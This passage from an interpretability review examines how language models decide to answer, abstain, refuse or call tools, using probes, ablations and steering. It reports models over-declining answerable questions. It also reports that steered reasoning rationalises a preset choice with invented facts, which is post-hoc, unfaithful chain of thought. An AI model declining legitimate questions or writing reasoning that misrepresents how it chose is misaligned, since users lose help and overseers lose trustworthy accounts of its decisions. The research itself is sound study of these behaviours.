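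The meaning of the labels explains part of this. Suppose one C-component subtracts 1 from the margin on answerable questions and 5 on unanswerable ones, and all the other components together add 4 to both. The margins are then +3 and −1, so the model correctly answers the answerable questions and abstains on the unanswerable ones. Without the C-component, both margins are +4, so the model answers everything and the margin no longer distinguishes the two kinds of question.

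The AUROC results fit this explanation. Ablating the C-components lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, and in Qwen 3.5 4B it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Ablating the same number of random components outside the circuit lowered it by about 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that the C-components maintain the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions.

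The scoring may also contribute. Only 17 tokens count as starting an abstention, so a model too damaged to write a sensible reply would usually count as answering.

Ablating the A-components switched 17.1% of decisions to answering and 7.8% to abstaining, with little change in AUROC. Nguyen and colleagues see this as evidence that A-components normally correct the margin towards abstention. But the imbalance comes from two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight, an average of 9.2% of decisions switched to answering and 9.5% to abstaining, so ablation had no consistent effect in either direction.

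The names fit the amplification results better. When the C-components' outputs were multiplied by up to 3, the models answered 41.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 29.6%, and declined 21.0% of answerable ones, down from 32.0%. Amplifying the A-components had the reverse effect, with the models answering 19.7% of unanswerable questions and declining 41.5% of answerable ones. The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because Nguyen and colleagues measured each decrease on questions the model had got wrong, where any change of decision counts as an improvement.

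Removing the C-components and amplifying them both led to more answering. If these components acted only through their direct contributions, the two changes would have had opposite effects, so some of the effect must come from how later layers respond to the change.

Amplifying the C-components' outputs much more strongly, by a factor of 1,000, almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but doing the same to the A-components still left the models answering about 26% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that A-components are too weak to guarantee abstention. But at that strength a component's output is far larger than everything else in the residual stream, and the model is probably no longer processing the question normally. Because nearly the whole vocabulary counts as answering, this damage alone could produce much of the difference between the two results.

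### A classifier that reads the components

The separate contributions are useful for predicting whether a question is answerable, even if the names given to them are not. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this prediction from the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in a model's circuit, plus a few summary statistics such as their average. The system abstains if the predicted probability is below a threshold, whatever the model itself would have done.

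On held-out questions, the classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. The share of answerable questions that the system declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The share of unanswerable questions that it answered fell much less, from about 30% to 25% (figures implied by the accuracy, since half the questions were answerable). The classifier thus mainly reduced excessive caution, even though Nguyen and colleagues designed it to address unwarranted answers.

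The classifier can be more accurate than the model's own output because the margin gives every contribution the same weight. Suppose one component adds between 0 and 8 depending on the topic, regardless of whether the question is answerable, and another subtracts 1 on answerable questions and 4 on unanswerable ones. If the topic component adds only 0.5 on an answerable question, the margin is −0.5 and the model wrongly abstains. If it adds 8 on an unanswerable question, the margin is +4 and the model wrongly answers. A classifier could get both questions right by ignoring the topic component and abstaining whenever the other component subtracts more than 2.5.

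AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.864, so a better threshold alone would not explain the improvement. Most of the gain didn't require a neural network, since logistic regression, which learns one weight per input, improved accuracy by 10.6 points.

The classifier also had an advantage over the model because it learned from labelled questions in the same benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 21 points on KUQ, from 71% to 92%, and by 7 or 8 points on the other two. KUQ's questions about unsolved research problems and future events may be easy to recognise from their subject matter. But the classifier also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

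A classifier trained on random components outside the circuit was about 69% accurate, no better than the model itself. This comparison favours the circuit, because Nguyen and colleagues had already used the answerability labels to select its components. HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's full activations, reached 79% with the same training questions. Information about answerability is therefore also available outside the circuit, and the circuit is a compact way to read it.

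### How well the word "circuit" fits

Interpretability researchers usually reserve "circuit" for a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit accounts for much of the choice, as measured by how often its contributions alone gave the margin the correct sign. They did so in 88.4% of cases, and in most of the exceptions the margin was close to zero.

The circuit doesn't always account for the model's decision, though. In one example, Ministral 3B was given a passage in which many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament after an election, and was asked whose key figures *had* returned. The circuit contributed −5.22 to the margin, a strong push towards abstaining, but everything outside it contributed about +6.6. The full margin was therefore +1.37, and the model replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The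 benchmark counts this as an unwarranted answer, although the reply arguably corrects the question's mistake.

A larger problem is that Nguyen and colleagues optimised the gates for whether questions were answerable, not for what the model chose. Their method would treat a component that pushes equally hard towards answering on every question as irrelevant, because it doesn't help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Yet such a component could set the model's general willingness to answer. If a model compares its evidence with a threshold, this method could find the components that supply the evidence and miss those that set the threshold. It could also miss a constant push towards abstaining, such as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

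The margin also reflects both whether the model answers and what it says. It comes from the same logits that determine the text, so a head that retrieves "Paris" raises the margin by making "Paris" more likely. The ablations tested whether models still answered, not whether they gave the same answer, so they don't show that any component affects only the choice to answer or abstain.

There may be more than one circuit. When Nam and colleagues applied the original method to Llama models, they found several sets of heads, with little overlap, that could each support the same task. Across their tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of ten runs, but few had the same role in every run. A head's role depended on which other heads were active. Nguyen and colleagues guard against this by requiring agreement between runs, and they say their circuit describes components as a group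 and doesn't explain what each one computes.

At a finer scale, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the individual units inside MLP sublayers, can predict when it will invent an answer. They link these neurons causally to excessive compliance with users. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the original work tested whether its classifiers transferred between datasets, but not whether the same neurons recurred. A classifier can transfer even if training on another dataset would have selected different neurons. Researchers also have yet to show whether refusals share the components behind abstention, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for safety.

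The commit-abstain experiments exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as "Lyon" for the capital of France. Ren, Li and colleagues applied a similar gating method to confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026). They sorted a model's answers by whether they were correct and whether the model gave them a probability of at least 0.5. They looked for attention heads that supported the confident wrong answers, and for heads that did not support the confident correct ones.

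Switching off six to eight of these heads usually gave a good balance between calibration and accuracy. The method improved calibration across five benchmarks in models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, Ren and colleagues optimised the gates to reproduce the model's own answers, so their selection of heads depends more directly on the model's behaviour. But the models had no option to abstain, so it is unclear whether the heads behind confident mistakes also affect the choice to answer.

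## Whether one mechanism serves every kind of choice

The commit-abstain circuit concerns a single choice, between answering and abstaining. A decision module in the strong sense would serve many choices. One way to look for such a module is to compare judgements that lead to similar replies and see whether they also have similar causes inside the network. These four are easy to confuse from outside:

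| Judgement | Example prompt | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | "Who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony?" | "I don't know", if it can't recall Rod Steiger |
| The question has no answer | "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" | "I don't think that novel exists" |
| The model's own answer was wrong | "You said the capital of France is Lyon. Is that correct?" | "No, it's Paris" |
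| The request is harmful | "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door." | "I can't help with that" |

The Oscar question comes from Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), and the novel and lock examples come from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. The categories overlap in practice. A model may not be able to tell a novel that doesn't exist from a real one it never learned about, and some researchers use invented names to represent missing knowledge.

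### Confidence in an answer and the existence of an answer

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one confidence score could detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered up to 300 questions from SelfAware, a benchmark in which some questions have no definite answer. Wagner measured answer confidence from the token probabilities, and trained a probe at the end of the prompt to detect answerability. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale:

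| Signal | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Answer confidence separated correct answers from everything else, but it was about the same for wrong answers as for unanswerable questions. Across the five models, classifiers using answer confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 for correctness and only 0.54 to 0.67 for answerability. Probes on the models' internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99 for answerability but hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

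The training labels put correct and wrong answers in the same class, which could have made the probe group them. Wagner therefore trained another probe without any wrong answers. The new probe still grouped wrong answers with correct ones, and it separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

The near-perfect scores are partly due to the benchmark. A classifier that saw only the words of the SelfAware questions reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions tend to cover different subjects from the answerable ones. Wagner also used 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which contained a false assumption. On these, the words alone scored 0.59, answer confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, and the internal probes scored 0.69 to 0.73. So the models have some internal information about false assumptions that their answer confidence doesn't reflect, but the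 signal is moderate.

Telling Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions mostly made it object more often, without making it much better at choosing when to. With this instruction in the prompt, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained a false assumption and 57% of those that didn't. Wagner then gave the instruction for only 35% of the questions, selected with the probe. The model challenged 42% of the questions with false assumptions and 14% of those without, compared with 26% and 20% when the 35% were selected at random.

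### Shared components for uncertainty and recall

The signal for correctness may come from the same components that retrieve the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 32 times, then trained a probe on its last layer to predict how often it would be right, and used the probe's output as the measure of confidence.

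One experiment used 100 factual questions, such as which instrument the musician Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues erased the subject's name from the input, restored the original activations at one location at a time, and measured both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's confidence. If the same components produce both, a restoration should have the same proportional effect on each:

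(restored − erased) / (original − erased) is equal for the answer and the confidence

Suppose erasing the name lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one location brings the answer's probability halfway back, to 0.5, the confidence should rise to 0.6, also halfway. In most models, this rule explained over 60% of the variation in the answer's probability.

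Teplica and colleagues also ablated whole attention and MLP sublayers, using four sets of general-knowledge and exam questions. Sublayers that mattered more for accuracy tended to matter more for confidence. The relationship was weaker here, typically explaining about a third of the variation, but it was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

These results suggest that information about whether an answer will be right comes largely from the process of retrieving it. But we can't tell from a probe alone whether the model uses this information when it abstains. The attention heads that carried the answer to the end of the prompt were often in different layers from those that carried the uncertainty, so the two may have a common source but partly separate routes.

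This is closer to a first-order account than the earlier findings on verbal confidence, which suggested that the model evaluates its answer after giving it. The findings are compatible because Teplica and colleagues measured confidence before the model wrote anything. A model could get an initial estimate from retrieval and a later one from reading its own answer.

### Signals for correctness and for abstaining

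A model that abstained whenever it expected to be wrong would need only one signal for both abstaining and expecting an error. Kazei looked for the two signals separately in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using probes on activations from just before the first word of the reply. Kazei calls abstaining "refusal", but the questions were harmless. Each probe had to outperform classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words and topic, so its margin over them measures what the activations add.

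Llama had a strong correctness signal. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places of varying fame, the probe beat the best question-based classifier by 24.9 percentage points. The probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei moved it between datasets without retraining. Most of the margin also remained after Kazei removed abstentions from the test, so the probe was not simply detecting that Llama was about to abstain.

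The equivalent margin on PopQA was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that training might explain it. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

Qwen3-1.7B nevertheless had a detectable abstention signal. On Kazei's own 784 questions, a probe distinguished upcoming abstentions from wrong answers 7.4 points better than the question-based classifiers did. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, so the model may have been responding more to recent dates than to any assessment of whether it could answer.

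Steering showed that this signal controls how a reply begins more than whether the model abstains. Kazei pushed Qwen towards abstaining on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At the higher strengths, nearly all the replies began with typical abstention words, such as "As of", but only 30% abstained, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect.

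Pushing the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers, while 93% to 100% of correct answers stayed correct. The direction therefore affects whether Qwen attempts an answer but does not remove its factual knowledge. This partly meets the requirement that a module's choice and the content can vary independently. However, a strong push towards abstaining left only about half of the correct answers intact. Kazei also intervened in the last layer, which Kazei describes as where the model writes its choice into the output, but the model may make the choice elsewhere.

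### How far abstention overlaps with refusal

Abstaining and refusing both withhold an answer, so they are the pair most likely to share a mechanism. Three studies from the second half of 2026 compared them: *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*; *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues); and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues). All three computed one direction for abstention and another for refusal, each from the difference between prompts a model should decline and prompts it should answer. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two directions.

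| Study | Models | Prompts behind the abstention direction | Similarity to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | Qwen3-4B | Ambiguous questions | 0.09 |
| *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | Qwen3-4B | Questions about invented things | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | Three kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25 to 0.68 |
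| Son and colleagues | Two versions each of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | Questions about invented or unverifiable things | 0.70 to 0.79 |

Differences in method probably explain much of this range. Son and colleagues reported the similarity at the layer where it was highest, and they used the same templates for abstention and refusal prompts. One template began "How can I find the phone number for" and ended with either an invented person or a real, private one. The Qwen3-4B figures come from comparing directions from different layers, using abstention and refusal prompts about unrelated subjects.

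A low similarity also doesn't establish that the mechanisms are separate. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found three directions between 50° and 81° apart (81° is a cosine similarity of about 0.16) that all made the model start its reply as if it were abstaining. The effects of changing a direction are better evidence of whether mechanisms are separate than the angle between directions.

Lim and colleagues first looked for something common to three kinds of unanswerable question: those whose answer is missing from a passage, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The directions for the three kinds had similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another. A single shared direction captured 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with the 33% expected if the three had been perpendicular. Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia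 questions that they had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same size had little effect.

Adding the refusal direction instead of the abstention direction changed the wording of the replies. For the question "Who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony?", Llama's reply under abstention steering was that there was no record of such a person. Its reply under refusal steering was "I can't provide information on that." Between 87% and 96% of replies under abstention steering mentioned problems such as missing information or a false premise, while at least 96% of those under refusal steering mentioned safety or gave a similar refusal.

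Abstention and refusal were still connected. Changing the abstention direction also affected how all three models handled harmful requests, and the overlap between the directions didn't fully explain this. Developers who adjust abstention would therefore also need to check refusal. The abstention direction also made models decline ordinary conversation, so it may represent a general tendency to withhold a reply. In Qwen3-4B, changing the direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention on invented things but not refusal, while changing either of the other two directions affected all three behaviours.

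Son and colleagues make the strongest case for a shared mechanism. They propose that a model first commits to declining and later specifies why, which they call "commit-then-specify". The abstention and refusal directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network. In the last layer, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the abstention and refusal directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

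The order of these two steps is less certain than the overlap. A probe trained to detect refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on abstentions, but one trained on abstentions was only 58% to 63% accurate on refusals, where guessing gives 50%. This asymmetry was present from the early layers, so refusals and abstentions were already distinguishable well before the model chose its wording. Son and colleagues also measured the late divergence without rescaling the vectors. Vectors in the residual stream usually grow from layer to layer, which would make late differences look larger. The shared direction might also represent a problem with the request, such as a suspicious name, before any choice to decline.

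### A workspace for content

A more general mechanism might handle other choices as well as declining. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers describe a small set of internal representations that Claude models can report and use for many different tasks. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers compare only the functions and take no position on whether models have experiences.

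They found the representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final vectors at that position and later ones, then averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix, J, that translates an intermediate vector into words:

word scores = softmax(output matrix × normalised(J × residual stream vector))

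A high score for "spider" means the vector contains something that tends to make the model say "spider", now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the model is about to write in a particular case. Typically, about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers call the combinations of these directions the J-space.

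To test whether the model uses this content, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another's and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it wrote "6", although the prompt named neither animal. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so different computations could use the same representation. But in a wider set of such tests, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials.

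In one experiment, the prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, the last of which was A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Words related to "repeat" were prominent in the J-space after a happy outcome, and words related to "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the model's choice in both cases.

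This shows that a representation of the chosen strategy can determine an action, but not that the J-space selects the strategy. Some earlier computation had to combine the outcome with the instructions to arrive at "switch", and a later one had to combine "switch" with the previous choice to arrive at B. The J-space may only have carried the result from one to the other. In about the last 8% of layers, its content changes from such intermediate ideas to the next word of the output.

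Many choices also bypass the J-space, which suggests that no single decision module handles every choice. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in Spanish. All three tasks used information about the language, but only the first two depended on the J-space.

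The workspace is therefore better evidence for shared content than for a shared decision mechanism. A signal such as "unknown" or "harmful" could pass through it and affect several kinds of reply, but none of these swap experiments tested whether a model answers or abstains.

### Several assessments with partly shared effects

Wagner's results are hard to reconcile with a single mechanism based on confidence in the answer, because that confidence barely distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The differences between Llama and Qwen are also evidence against a universal mechanism, since a model can learn when to abstain without a strong signal of whether its answer is right.

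Fully separate mechanisms don't fit the evidence well either. Recall and uncertainty depend on many of the same components, and interventions on abstention can affect refusal. The best explanation is that models make several assessments, partly from shared information, and that some of these feed into a common tendency to withhold an answer. That tendency is the closest to a general decision mechanism, but it covers only abstention and refusal. A model can judge an earlier answer wrong without withholding anything. For example, Gemma 3 could label its own trivia answers as incorrect when it had no option to abstain.

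None of these studies compared all four judgements in the same model. A direct test would change each signal in turn and measure the effect on the model's willingness to abstain, question a premise, reject its own answer and refuse. The evidence for a general decision module would be much stronger if changing one signal consistently affected all four without altering the model's assessments of the facts and the request.

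## Choices that can be read before the model starts to reason

Most of the models discussed so far replied immediately, so a choice that researchers could read at the end of the prompt was about to appear in the text anyway. Reasoning models write hundreds of tokens before they reply, but several research groups argue that these models often choose before they start reasoning, then write reasoning that leads to that choice.

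A probe might be able to predict a model's final choice before the first reasoning token for several reasons. The choice may already be settled, so that reasoning can't change it. The model may only have a leaning, which reasoning usually confirms but can overturn. Or the probe may have detected a feature of the question that predicts the outcome, such as a mention of the weather when a weather tool is available.

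### Predicting tool calls

In April 2026, researchers tested the claim on the choice between calling a tool and replying without one. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model avoids calling a tool when it should not, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests tool use more generally.

Linear probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the final action with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Their predictions also tended to agree with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning. In a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, this agreement was weaker at first.

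The probes did worse about 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered. The model's choice may have briefly become less settled. A more mundane explanation is that reasoning tends to begin by restating the request ("The user is asking for..."), and the activations at those tokens may mostly encode the restatement. Later tokens could still access the earlier information through attention, which would explain the recovery.

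The researchers then used activations from before the reasoning to build a steering vector, and tried to suppress or induce tool calls in 100 examples each:

| Model | Benchmark | Steering strength | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 45% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

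Steering along an unrelated direction changed no decisions, so the effect was not just from disturbing the model. But GLM's high rates on BFCL came from much stronger steering, and on When2Call GLM mostly kept its original choice.

Steering worked best on requests that a model normally reasoned about for longer. For example, when the researchers induced tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the model's unsteered reasoning had averaged 420 tokens in the cases that changed and 158 in those that didn't. The unsteered reasoning was longer in the changed cases for all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one the difference was tiny. If the model reasons for longer when a request is less clear-cut, its early choice was probably less firm in the cases that changed.

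### How the reasoning changes under steering

In one example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a tool that finds hair stylists by city. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.9992, and without steering the model made the call after five sentences. With steering against the call, its reasoning was nearly three times as long. The reasoning cited "New York, NY", an example in the tool's description, as a sign that the tool might need a state as well as a city, and the model ended by asking the user for more information. Steering could therefore change even a choice that the probe had predicted with near certainty.

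In another example, the same kind of steering added doubts to the model's reasoning about whether a weather tool would accept the Mexican state of Quintana Roo. The reasoning became more than three times as long, but the model still called the tool. Steering towards a call could fail too. When a user asked for an application's name and version, the steered model first wrote that it needed a weather function. It then checked the available tools, found none that fitted and made no call.

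The researchers used two other language models to classify such changes. The two models agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool on When2Call. In 53, the reasoning justified the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as missing information, but dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the most common change was longer hesitation.

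The researchers describe the invented support as rationalisation. But if no tool fits a request, the model can only argue for calling one by inventing something or dismissing an obstacle. Steering might instead have changed the model's assessment of whether a tool fitted, and reasoning from that changed assessment would produce much the same text.

### Need for a tool and the choice to call one

A probe for tool calls could also be detecting whether the request needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could detect this need before generation began, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The information was present even when a model failed to act on it.

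A detector of whether a request needs a tool could score highly at predicting whether the model calls one. Suppose that 50 of 100 requests need a tool, and the model calls one for 45 of those and for 5 of the others. A perfect detector of need would then predict the model's calls with an AUROC of 0.9, even though it contained no information about the choice itself. The ten requests where the need and the model's action differ can help distinguish a detector of need from a detector of the choice.

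*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore uses separate probes for need and action. The action probes were most accurate near the end of the prompt and in late layers. Across many layers and positions, they scored at least 0.4 on a correlation measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The action can therefore be read separately from the need, though imperfectly at many of those points.

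The wording of a request can also reveal which tool is appropriate. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a separate text encoder given only the request identified the tool about as well as the model's activations did. The activations of some base models also indicated the correct tool, even though those models were poor at generating the call. Shuffling the list of tools is one way to distinguish the model's choice from the tool the request suggests. If the model then picks a different tool for the same request, activations that reflect its choice should change too, but a classifier that ignores the list's order can't explain the change.

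### Answers before a chain of thought

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early choices of answer in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. These are not reasoning models, but the prompt told them to think step by step. The questions had two possible answers and covered four tasks:

- Whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.
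- Whether an action is socially acceptable.
- Whether a sentence about sport is plausible.
- Whether a conclusion follows from a description, such as the order of three books on a shelf.

Cox and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They shuffled which answer was option A, so the probe had to detect the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

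They also tested how much the models needed their reasoning. For 50 correctly answered questions per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with an edited version that implied the wrong answer. The third column of the table gives the average across the five models, and the other columns give the range.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
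|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers during the reasoning. This makes sense, because a model can immediately recognise that an iPhone is out of place but has to combine several statements to put the books in order.

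This pattern has exceptions. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes averaged 0.91. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) but had the highest probe score, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Some probe scores may therefore be low because the model can't solve the problems well at any stage, or because it encodes the answer in a form that a simple probe can't read.

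The near-perfect scores on anachronisms are hard to explain if the probe only detected the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 87% of the time after reasoning, so a probe that detected anachronisms perfectly would have predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of only about 0.9. The probe scored 1.00 after rounding, so it must have predicted the model's mistakes too. It could have done this by detecting words that mislead the model. Cox and colleagues think the probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible", that determine the answer in context, rather than a dedicated signal for "my answer is yes".

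The ellipsis test shows that the model often didn't need the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model had already chosen its answer. After the ellipsis, the model still had to process the words "So the best answer is:", and it could have worked out the answer there.

### Steering an answer through its reasoning

Cox and colleagues next steered the models away from answers they had got right. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this reversed more than half of the answers. Steering along perpendicular directions of the same size also changed answers, at rates that levelled off around 50%, the rate expected from random guessing between two options. The answer direction was more effective in every case, especially in the larger models.

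The steered model reached the new answer in different ways. In one case, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence about him was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because a false premise supports the conclusion. In another, the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that they were not. They call this non-entailment, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

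Confabulation suggests that steering did more than damage the model, since the false premise has to fit the new answer. But more than half of the altered replies were simply incoherent. When Cox and colleagues drew 200 of them at random to check the consistency of their judge, GPT-5-mini, it had classified 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either. (The remaining five counted as sound reasoning, probably by mistake.)

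The larger problem is that the steering vector could have changed the final answer directly. It came from activations before the reasoning, but Cox and colleagues added it at every later token, including those of the answer. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the intervention changed an earlier commitment. A stronger test would apply the vector only at the last token before the reasoning.

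The method also worked poorly in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed almost no answers. They suggest that training makes reasoning models depend more on what they write. But the tool-call experiment changed the actions of two reasoning models, so this can't be true of every model and choice.

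### Forecasts with the reasoning removed

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used a more direct test on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. A typical question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have the first court hearing. Most prompts included news articles. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section to force the model to answer immediately, then compared that answer with its most common answer over ten runs with full reasoning.

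The model's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions from a different source. Its stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test). Reasoning improved accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

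This doesn't necessarily mean the model was committed to its first answer. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's list of likely candidates. Reasoning can't help much when a model lacks the relevant information, even if its choice is still open.

The model also began with a spread of possible answers, not just one. To measure the spread, the researchers took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy:

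*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The entropy of the model's probabilities over the eight answers is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.69 if two are equally likely and about 2.1 if all eight are. The immediate answer was right 54% of the time in the third of questions with the lowest entropy and 9% of the time in the third with the highest. Reasoning then concentrated the probability further on the leading answer for about two-thirds of questions.

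Although the early answer isn't always final, using a classifier based on this spread to choose when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Probes at the end of the prompt in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter forecaster predicted whether the forecast would be right, not what it would be, with an AUROC of about 0.76. A model can be in a position to answer correctly without having picked an answer, so the evidence for early forecasts comes from forced answering, not from these probes.

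### Rhymes chosen before the line

Models can also select content in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ends with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

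Models don't always plan rhymes this way. The original study found features for the planned word in only about half of its poems. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the test on small open models, and interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines. The interventions almost always affected the next token but had no influence six words later. These models appear to choose the rhyme only when they write it, although a plan could exist in a form that the method can't detect.

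Size may explain the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering at the end of the first line changed the later rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't necessarily prepare for it. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a way to test this by removing the context that set up the rhyme and having the model complete the second line again from all but its last word. In a similar test, the Qwen3 models were given the words they had written under steering and completed the line without steering. They returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, which indicates that the target rhyme had little effect on the words before it.

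### Choosing whether to speak

The clearest counterexample to early choice comes from a task in which the model can stay silent. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B excerpts from conversations between several people and asked whether an assistant should intervene at that point, for example to correct a mistake. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without reasoning, so they could compare the two modes in the same model.

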